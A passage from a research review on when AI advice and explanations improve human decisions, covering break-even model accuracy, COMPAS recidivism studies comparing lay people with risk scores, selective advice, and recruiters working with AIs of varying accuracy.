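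The next table compares persuasive and revealing explanations for someone who is right 63% of the time, makes errors independent of the model's, and accepts 40% of advice, right or wrong, when there is no explanation. A persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates to 60%. A revealing explanation leaves acceptance of right advice at 40% but lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 20%.

| Model accuracy | Assisted accuracy, no explanation | With a persuasive explanation | With a revealing explanation |
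|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 59% | 57% | 65% |
| 63% | 63% | 63% | 68% |
| 83% | 71% | 75% | 73% |

With the strongest model, the persuasive explanation helps more than the revealing one. An experiment that uses only a strong model can therefore make explanations look successful even if they don't help anyone spot a mistake. Lai and Tan's heatmap, for example, helped mostly by making people agree with a strong model. With the weakest model, the two kinds of explanation have opposite effects, because a persuasive explanation leaves the break-even accuracy at 63% and a revealing one lowers it to 46%.

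### A model no better than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal's group chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the questions.

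Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlights, either for the predicted answer only or for both answers in different colours. For the test questions, it was a short written argument. The researchers adapted the arguments for right answers from a preparation book and wrote matching ones for wrong answers, so that participants couldn't spot the AI's mistakes from clumsy explanations.

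In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence, without an explanation, were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone in the main study. Those who also saw highlights for the predicted answer were right 88% of the time, and no explanation did significantly better than confidence alone in any task. Zhang and colleagues' much smaller experiment with bar charts had also found no gain from explanations.

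On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages, as the formula predicts for persuasive explanations when a and h are about equal.

In the book review task, by contrast, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did about 5% better on the reviews it got wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suspect that seeing such obvious errors made participants more careful.

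The researchers also tried showing the case for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain predictions, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Doubting a prediction helps only if the person can then find the right answer, which may be hard when the AI is unsure.

People liked some of these explanations even though the explanations didn't make their decisions more accurate. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw this adaptive design with highlights chosen by one of the researchers said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Asking users whether explanations help is therefore a poor way to find out whether explanations improve their decisions.

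### Knowing enough to spot a mistake

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide to overrule a model by asking 26 participants to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Participants overruled the model when they had a strong feeling about the answer, when the explanation relied on a feature they thought was irrelevant or misread, or when they believed AI handles that kind of case badly.

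Feature weights show how the model reached its answer, but not how someone ought to reach it. If a chart shows that part-time work raised a person's predicted income, only users who already have some idea of how working hours affect income will notice that something is wrong. Other users may learn the model's mistake.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, showing people feature weights did not make them more accurate than they were alone, and it increased over-reliance on the AI. Showing them similar examples reduced over-reliance and helped them do better with the AI than either did alone. Each example included the model's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see where the model had failed on a comparable case. They could also form their own view of which features mattered, and the examples interfered less with their usual way of thinking than feature weights did.

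These participants were not typical users. Almost three-quarters had graduate degrees, and 42% called themselves experts with machine learning tools. Thinking aloud probably also made them pay more attention than most online workers do. The study is therefore better evidence of how people catch mistakes than of how often they do.

In an earlier experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks that differ in how familiar they feel to people: predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. They tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it appropriately. Chen and colleagues report that similar examples did worse than feature weights at improving appropriate reliance in that experiment. The two experiments used different kinds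 of examples and different data, so they don't show that either type of explanation is better in general.

### Making a mistake cheap to check

People may also have the knowledge to catch a mistake but not think it worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat checking an explanation as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. When the researchers made a task harder to do alone, people who saw explanations used them and over-relied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. People over-relied more when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when they were offered a bonus for doing the task properly. Participants also gave up money to have an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

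If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the case, the explanation saves the user no work, and agreeing with the model is easier than doing either. This could account for many of the disappointing results.

The same reasoning implies that model accuracy should affect how carefully people check. Suppose each right answer earns ten cents, and checking always catches any mistake and reveals the correct answer. Checking is then worth an average of half a cent per case with a model that is right 95% of the time, and four cents with one that is right 60% of the time. Explanations may therefore help more with a weak model, provided users know it is weak.

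Lower over-reliance doesn't lower the break-even accuracy, however, if people become equally suspicious of right predictions.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of explanations that are easy to check. A concept bottleneck model first identifies which of a short list of concepts are present, then calculates its prediction from that list alone. A user who sees that the model has missed a bird's striped chest can correct the list, which updates the prediction.

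Bogani and colleagues ran one study with 363 people, who judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another with 342, who told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items without feedback. Participants worked alone, with only a model's prediction, with the prediction and six concepts, or with concepts they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items for everyone who had its help.

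| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and concepts | Prediction and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds, all | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds, model wrong | 69% | 55% | 50% | 60% |

The first three figures in the last row are calculated from the two rows above it and could be off by almost five points because of rounding.

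With the emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). The overall averages imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the concepts helped people reject wrong predictions without making them reject more right ones. But each person saw only two wrong predictions, and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

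With the birds, fixed concepts seem instead to have persuaded people to follow the model. People who saw them were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction when the model was right, and perhaps less accurate when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant. Editable concepts may have kept most of the gain when the model was right and limited the loss in accuracy when it was wrong.

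For the birds, seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 11 points over working alone when the model was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of model accuracy, the model would have to be right more than about 56% of the time to help. This break-even accuracy is about 54% with fixed concepts and 38% with editable ones. The drop to 38% depends on a few hundred decisions about wrong predictions, so it is tentative and worth testing in a larger experiment.

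Participants changed the concepts the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. They were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed something and 79% of the others. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and editing made no difference to accuracy. This may be because people disagree more about whether an email puts the reader under time pressure than about whether a bird's chest is striped.

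Although the bird task was the less familiar of the two, participants didn't need to know the sparrows. They only needed to recognise the features in the list, and the model identified the species. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that people need knowledge to catch a model's mistakes.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the bird study's editable group to 86%, significantly higher than with the prediction alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is less reliable than the original, because people who choose to edit may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that carefulness fully explains the increase, because excluding people who never edited made no difference in the email study.

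### Varying accuracy and explanation together

To test directly whether explanations shift the break-even accuracy, an experiment could vary both the model's accuracy and whether explanations are shown, then compare the final decisions with unaided ones. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. It asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction and a rule that was enough to produce it. Everyone learned the right answer after each of the 50 cases.

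The model's accuracy averaged 84% on the income cases and 69% on the defendant cases. In the income task, both groups that saw predictions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the explanations.

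In the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly, but any difference would probably have been hard to detect. People working alone were right 63.7% of the time, and copying every prediction would have raised that by only 5.5 percentage points. By the formula, someone who accepted 40% of the model's advice would gain about two points, and an explanation that raised acceptance to 60% would add about one more. With groups of 50 and the variation between people in this task, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three points.

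In the reoffending task, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model on their cases, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules. This is a slight hint that the rules persuaded people to follow the model's predictions, but the difference could be due to chance, and Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that people followed explained predictions more often overall.

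Each participant saw a different random set of cases, so the model's accuracy also varied from person to person. For each extra point of model accuracy, people's accuracy rose by about 0.7 points, whether or not they saw rules. Part of this rise probably has nothing to do with the model's advice, because easier cases raise the model's accuracy and would raise people's accuracy even without advice. The unaided participants could have shown how large this part was, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

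*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied model accuracy much more widely. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged them again with predictions from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers trained the 3% classifier on reversed answers. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw four highlighted words that had driven the prediction, and others saw four words highlighted at random.

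To check these descriptions of the highlights, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original predictions at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

The next table gives results for the 286 people who completed the study properly. The last two columns show how often people changed their first answer to match a prediction when they had the opportunity.

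| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Changed to a right prediction | Changed to a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
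| 3% | random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |

Accuracy influenced trust more than explanations did. No version of a less accurate classifier earned more trust than any version of a more accurate one, and highlights did not make people trust the classifier with 3% accuracy. Faithful highlights never raised self-reported trust and lowered it for the best classifier, perhaps because people expected human-like reasons and saw statistical ones. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy.

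People who saw faithful highlights from the 97% accurate classifier said they trusted it less than people who saw no highlights did, but they were significantly more likely to adopt its mistakes (36% compared with 6%). However, the classifier made only about one mistake per person, and each group had about 32 people, so these percentages represent roughly 11 or 12 people in the first group and two in the second.

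The results for the 76% classifier rest on three or four classifier mistakes per person and show no sign that highlights helped people spot wrong predictions. People accepted wrong predictions 0.33 times as often as right ones without highlights, 0.44 times as often with faithful highlights and 0.68 times as often with random ones. For someone who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the classifier's, these ratios imply break-even accuracies of 57%, 64% and 73%. The estimates are crude because people also change their minds when they judge the same tweet twice, and Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

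*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence that explanations make wrong outputs more persuasive. In its 2022 experiment, 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position. An algorithm's score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score.

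The charts for the low scores contained visible errors. One showed good grades and fluent English counting against an applicant whose CV listed both. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but their ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than the ratings of people who saw no charts. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference.

Even if the charts led people to give the algorithm's scores more weight in general, they would appear persuasive only when the algorithm was wrong. Explanations can move people only when they disagree with the algorithm, and in this experiment they disagreed with it mostly when it was wrong. Suppose someone would rate an applicant at 60 without help. If the algorithm's score is also 60, their rating will be 60 however much weight they give it. If the score is 30, giving it 20% of the weight leads to a rating of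 54, and giving it 40% leads to 48.

Explanations had a more welcome effect in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023). Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of high or low accuracy, and the model's explanations were either human-like or not. People trusted the accurate model more, and human-like explanations increased trust only in that model. However, this added trust might not make decisions more accurate, because people might also accept more of the model's mistakes.

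Bogani and colleagues describe one experiment that examined decisions and found explanations more useful with weaker models. In a version of blackjack, Furby and colleagues (2025) let some people change the concepts behind a model's advice, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten. Having this option seemed to improve decisions, particularly when the model was less accurate. This fits the idea that checking is more useful when there are more mistakes to find. But each condition had only 13 people and nobody played without the model, so the experiment can't show how weak a model could be and still help.

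## Lay people and risk scores in predicting reoffending

A model can do little to improve people's predictions of whether a defendant will be arrested again, because even good models are often wrong and untrained people do almost as well. That may be why the model in Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### The Broward County data

Much of this research uses the scores of a commercial tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), one of the most widely used risk assessments in the United States. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS works. Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, such as whether their parents have ever been in jail, and COMPAS gives them scores from 1 to 10 for general and for violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8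 to 10 as high. equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers describe a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Its dataset covers 7,214 defendants and records whether police arrested each one again within two years.

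An arrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. Police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and some of the people they arrest are innocent. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, add that heavier policing of poorer communities and people of colour can lead to more rearrests there. Judges' decisions also affect the data, because researchers can only observe whether someone reoffends if that person is released.

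If the errors in the records were random, they would lower every predictor's measured accuracy and narrow the gaps between predictors. Suppose 10% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. A person who correctly predicts the real behaviour of 75% of defendants would then score 70%, and a model that does so for 80% would score 74%. Errors that follow patterns of policing are a bigger problem, because a model trained on arrest records can learn those patterns and may then appear to predict crime better than it does.

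### Untrained people against COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of 400 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants, from a sample of 1,000, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. After every answer, workers learned whether it was right and saw their accuracy so far, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020).

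| Who made the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One participant, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| 20 participants pooled, told the defendant's race | 66.5% |
| 20 participants pooled, not told the defendant's race | 67% |

Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a simple formula using only two facts about each defendant was nearly as good as COMPAS. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026), several commentators have cited the study to argue that tools like COMPAS are no better than lay people in court.

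The conclusion depends on whether COMPAS is compared with individuals or groups. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that COMPAS was significantly more accurate than the average participant, and that participants matched it only in groups of 20. They also argue that the experiment made the task unusually easy, because participants saw only facts that help predict reoffending, received constant feedback, and earned a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time. Some of these researchers have spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessments, though they say they have no ties to COMPAS.

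Former jurors did about as well as Dressel and Farid's participants. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 former jurors to judge 200 of the same defendants, and the jurors were right 62.4% of the time. The paper also cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues from the same year, in which participants were right 60.2% of the time.

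Pooling the participants' predictions helped surprisingly little. If 20 people were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. The pooled predictions were right only 67% of the time, so participants must often have made the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the people who judged a defendant made the same prediction.

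### Errors by race

ProPublica found that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to give a higher-risk rating to Black defendants who did not reoffend as to white ones, and almost twice as likely to give a low-risk rating to white defendants who did reoffend as to Black ones (*Algorithmic fairness*, 2025). Tan and colleagues counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their averages over ten test samples show the same pattern for COMPAS and, less strongly, for pooled participants who didn't know the defendant's race.

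| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: false alarms among people not rearrested | 43% | 24% |
| Participants: false alarms among people not rearrested | 41% | 36% |
| COMPAS: misses among people rearrested | 31% | 50% |
| Participants: misses among people rearrested | 25% | 38% |

The size of these gaps is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives false alarm rates of 39% and 31% for COMPAS and 45% and 25% for participants.

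Holsinger and colleagues argue that such gaps in false alarm rates are mathematically unavoidable when a score is equally predictive for two groups with different rearrest rates. Suppose that in both groups police rearrest 60% of the people with a high score and 30% of those with a low one. If 60 of 100 people in the first group have a high score, 46% of those who aren't rearrested had a high score, which is the false alarm rate. If only 30 of 100 people in the second group have a high score, the rate is 20%. Even if the gap arises this way, the score could still be unfair if the difference in rearrest rates comes partly from policing.

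### When the algorithm regains its lead

Lin and colleagues tested whether Dressel and Farid's result depended on the conditions of their experiment. They had 645 people each estimate the chance of reoffending for 50 defendants, and counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Some participants received outcome feedback after every case and others received none. The researchers also varied the share of defendants who reoffended (the base rate) and how much participants knew about each defendant.

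The next table shows the results for the Broward County defendants. For participants who received feedback, it covers only their last ten answers, so that they had time to learn first.

| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| A simple statistical model | 68% | 89% |
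| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

On the original task, people were again almost as accurate as COMPAS, even without feedback. They did much worse at predicting violent rearrest, because they overestimated how common it was. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but only those who got feedback on the outcomes learned to predict rearrest less often, and they were still less accurate than COMPAS.

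Predicting "no" for everyone was as accurate as COMPAS on violent rearrest, so COMPAS's lead there doesn't show that it was good at identifying dangerous people. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. They used two other groups of offenders for this test. For these groups they had scores from another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and ten further facts on matters such as employment and drug use.

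With only a few facts about each person, participants ranked offenders about as well as the algorithms. Adding more facts barely changed the participants' rankings but improved those of the researchers' statistical model. In one group, where 9% of people went back to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who did. A random half would have contained about 50%. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a risk assessment tool, contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the model contained 80%.

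The algorithms were more accurate than people for two reasons. People predicted reoffending too often when it was rare, which feedback could partly correct. They also mostly didn't use additional information when it was available, while the algorithms did. Judges usually have a lot of information and little feedback, so both reasons could apply to them, although results from lay people can't confirm that. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new findings.

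### Why combining people and COMPAS adds little

Even if people and COMPAS are about equally accurate, combining their predictions could help if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested this with Dressel and Farid's data, pooling the 20 human predictions for each defendant.

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled people right | 49.0% | 15.9% |
| Pooled people wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% |

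Someone who always knew whether to trust the lay people or the risk score would be right about 81% of the time, since both were wrong on the other 19% of defendants. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 12%, so there was less to gain from choosing between them than their separate accuracies suggest. Both sets of predictions depended heavily on age and the number of previous offences, and both were wrong about people whose behaviour those facts didn't predict.

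The bigger difficulty is knowing whether to trust people or COMPAS when they disagree. Tan and colleagues trained models to combine both judgments with other facts about the defendants. On the 32% of defendants where people and COMPAS disagreed, the best combination had an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the best human score alone and 0.49 for COMPAS. Across all defendants, the best combination reached 0.74, versus 0.72 for people and 0.71 for COMPAS. These gains were within the margin of error.

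A person's own confidence may not help much either in deciding when to follow the model. The former jurors' bail decisions were right 65% of the time when they were confident and 62% when they weren't. Following the model only when unsure, which could work in the noisy-image task, requires a much clearer difference in accuracy between confident and unsure decisions.

Tan and colleagues suggest that experts with access to more facts might complement COMPAS better than these participants did. Their sample of disagreements was also small. Still, if a statistical model with all the available facts could barely tell which judgment was right, a person looking at the same facts and a risk score probably can't either.

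### People who see the risk score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment on people who used risk scores. In the pretrial task, 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested before trial or fail to appear in court. In the loan task, 732 workers estimated the chance that a borrower would fail to repay. Each participant judged 40 cases, giving estimates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

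The researchers trained a model for each task, with an AUC of 0.66 for defendants and 0.71 for loans. They scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the event doesn't happen and 0.51 if it does.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
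| Model's estimate shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate shown, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time (calculated) | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The model improved people's estimates in almost every condition, but people never did as well as the model alone. The last row is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in each task. It shows that someone who ignored every detail and always answered 30% would have beaten the people who only saw the model's estimate, and roughly matched the best group in the pretrial task.

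Much of the model's benefit may therefore have come from people learning how common bad outcomes were. Results from the group that answered first give some support for this. In the pretrial task, their first estimates, made before they saw the model's estimate for that case, scored an average of 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model. That difference was about two-thirds of the group's total gain, and the equivalent share in the loan task was about three-quarters. Participants seem to have learned from the model's estimates for earlier cases, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect.

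Asking people to answer before seeing the model's estimate gave significantly better results than simply showing them the estimate. Filling in the estimate as the default answer did not give significantly different results from simply showing it, and neither did a condition with explanations. If a number on the screen strongly anchors people, the default should also have changed their results. This is only indirect evidence about anchoring, because people's estimates can move towards the model's without becoming more accurate on average.

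Outcome feedback made people's predictions worse here, although it helped Lin and colleagues' participants. After seeing the first outcome, many people began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess what would happen instead of estimating how likely it was. In the pretrial task, the share of answers that matched the model fell from 43% on the first case to 26% on average afterwards. The two results are compatible because Green and Chen's scoring penalized extreme answers heavily, while Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures only counted which side of 50% an estimate fell on.

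### Judging the score, and treating defendants equally

Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were and how accurate they thought the model was. More confident participants did not do better in any condition. Participants' ratings of the model did not rise with its performance on their cases, and fell as its performance rose in three of the ten combinations of task and condition.

Judging the model was hard because everyone in a task used the same one, so its performance varied only with the 40 cases each person happened to see, and most participants never learned the outcomes. But those who did learn them were no better at judging the model.

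People also did not generally give more weight to the model's better estimates. They did so only when they saw explanations in the loan task. In the pretrial task, people who saw explanations gave more weight to the model's worse estimates. But chance plays a large part in these results. A well-judged estimate of 30% still scores badly when the defendant is one of the 30%, which nobody could know in advance.

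The model didn't use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, and they responded to the model differently for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured how far estimates moved from the average unaided estimate towards the model's. When the model's estimate was higher than the unaided average, the estimates of people who simply saw it moved 50% of the way for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Participants also tended to go above the model's estimate for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. Green and Chen had found similar bias in an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019).

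The differences were smallest when people gave their own estimate first. The gap in how far they moved their estimates fell from 38 percentage points to seven. Part of this fall may come from how the researchers measured movement, since for this group they used each person's first estimate as the starting point. But the gap in how far final estimates were from the model's also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6, and that measure doesn't depend on the starting point.

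### Showing the score only when it should help

If people can't tell when to follow a risk score, a second model might be used to decide when to show it. In Green and Chen's pretrial data, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people's first estimate was better than the risk score in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the score made their estimate worse.

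Noti and Chen used the same pretrial model and 300 defendants. They trained a second model on earlier participants' estimates to predict whether the risk score would be closer to the outcome than a person's first estimate. The second model used the case, the risk score and that first estimate to make its prediction. They then tested it with 1,096 people, who each judged 50 defendants and always made a first estimate before any risk score was shown. One group saw the risk score only when the second model recommended showing it, and others saw it always, never or at random. For a fifth group, the researchers used the actual outcomes to show the score exactly when it was more accurate than the person's first estimate.

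| When people saw the risk score | Squared-error score | Score acceptance when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the second model recommended it | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was better | 0.825 | 72% |

The second model showed the risk score in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it in 74%. People assisted in this way did significantly better than those who always saw the score. They also accepted it, meaning they copied it exactly, much more often. In the random group, people who saw the score less often accepted it more. But showing the score less often didn't improve decisions by itself, since the random group did worse than the group that always saw it.

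Whether people with selective advice performed about as well as the risk model, as Noti and Chen conclude, depends on the measure. The model did better on squared error, scoring about 0.80 to their 0.781. They did better only on a linear measure (1 minus the absolute difference between estimate and outcome), scoring 0.622 to the model's 0.60 or so. The linear measure rewards extreme answers, and someone who gave every defendant a 0% risk would score about 0.68 on it, higher than any group in the experiment.

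Always answering 30% would again score about 0.78 on squared error, the same as people with selective advice. Noti and Chen also turned estimates into decisions by treating anything above 30% as high risk. The error rates they report imply that people were right about 53% of the time without advice, 61% when they always saw the score and 68% with selective advice. Calling everyone low risk would also have been right about 68% of the time. The 30% cut-off was not chosen to maximise accuracy, so these figures understate what people could achieve. Compared with always showing the score, selective advice reduced false alarms from 38% to 23% but increased misses from 42% to 51%.

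Selective advice had mixed effects on racial disparities. People who received it no longer responded to the risk score differently for Black and white defendants. But their errors disadvantaged Black defendants more than unaided people's errors did, though less than the risk model's own errors did.

### A break-even with little room on either side

When about half of defendants are rearrested, unaided people are right about 62% of the time, COMPAS 65% and Lin and colleagues' model 68%. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, advice improves their accuracy only when the model is right more than 62% of the time. Accepting 40% of COMPAS's advice would then raise a person's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and accepting all of it would raise it by three. Even a large experiment could fail to detect the 1.2-point gain.

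Every model tested on this task was right less than 70% of the time, and none of these experiments supports a rule that a model must reach 70% to help. The experiments also can't show the accuracy below which a model stops helping, because none of them gave people a risk score that was clearly worse than their own judgment.

How well people choose between their own judgment and the score matters more here than a point or two of model accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' table, COMPAS and the pooled participants were almost equally accurate. COMPAS was right on 16.2% of defendants where the participants were wrong, and wrong on 15.9% where they were right. If the participants accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice*, their accuracy would rise by about 2.3 points. If those rates were reversed, it would fall by about 2.2 points.

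A risk score can help more easily when people estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no. Suppose someone always moves a share w of the way from their own estimate to the model's, and the two estimates differ by d. Then:

squared error = w × (model's squared error) + (1 − w) × (person's squared error) − w(1 − w)d²

The last term is the gain from averaging, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If someone moves halfway to the model's estimate, and their own estimate always differs from it by 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.01. A person who scores 0.750 alone, like Green and Chen's unaided participants, would then still score 0.750 with a model that scores only 0.730. There is no gain if they copy the model's estimate.

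A break-even point based on accuracy can be misleading when reoffending is rare. Lin and colleagues' participants were right about violent rearrest only 60% of the time without feedback. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 89% of the time, and a participant who accepted 40% of its advice would be right about 72% of the time. The model's accuracy would be far above the participants' own and the 70% threshold, but it couldn't distinguish dangerous defendants from others.

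## Professionals and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from online participants, who judge strangers for a few dollars and face none of the consequences. Professionals doing their own job might respond to a model differently. If they are more accurate on their own than online participants, a model must be more accurate to help them. But they may also have information that the model lacks, which should make its mistakes easier to reject. They also have a day's work to get through, so they may put less effort into each case if they trust the model.

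### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, studies recruiters' effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing site at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He advertised the work as an ordinary screening contract. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths.

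Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. All the recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, if they had one, learning after each application whether they were right. The results below come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback.

| AI accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Share of decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application |
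|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the 75% AI made better decisions than those with the 85% AI. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on a ten-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which overstates the results on accuracy.

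The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. So the better AI doesn't seem to have made recruiters less attentive than usual. The weaker AI made them slower, and perhaps more attentive, though they didn't open significantly more sections of each application.

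Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, and inattention can't explain this either. Someone who copied every recommendation without thinking would have scored 85%, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*. These recruiters lost accuracy by overruling the AI too often. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other to have performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

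The 53% in the table is oddly low. Recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI would still have matched it on about 61% of applications if their errors were independent, because both were usually right. Either these recruiters deliberately contradicted the AI, or the figure measures something other than simple agreement.

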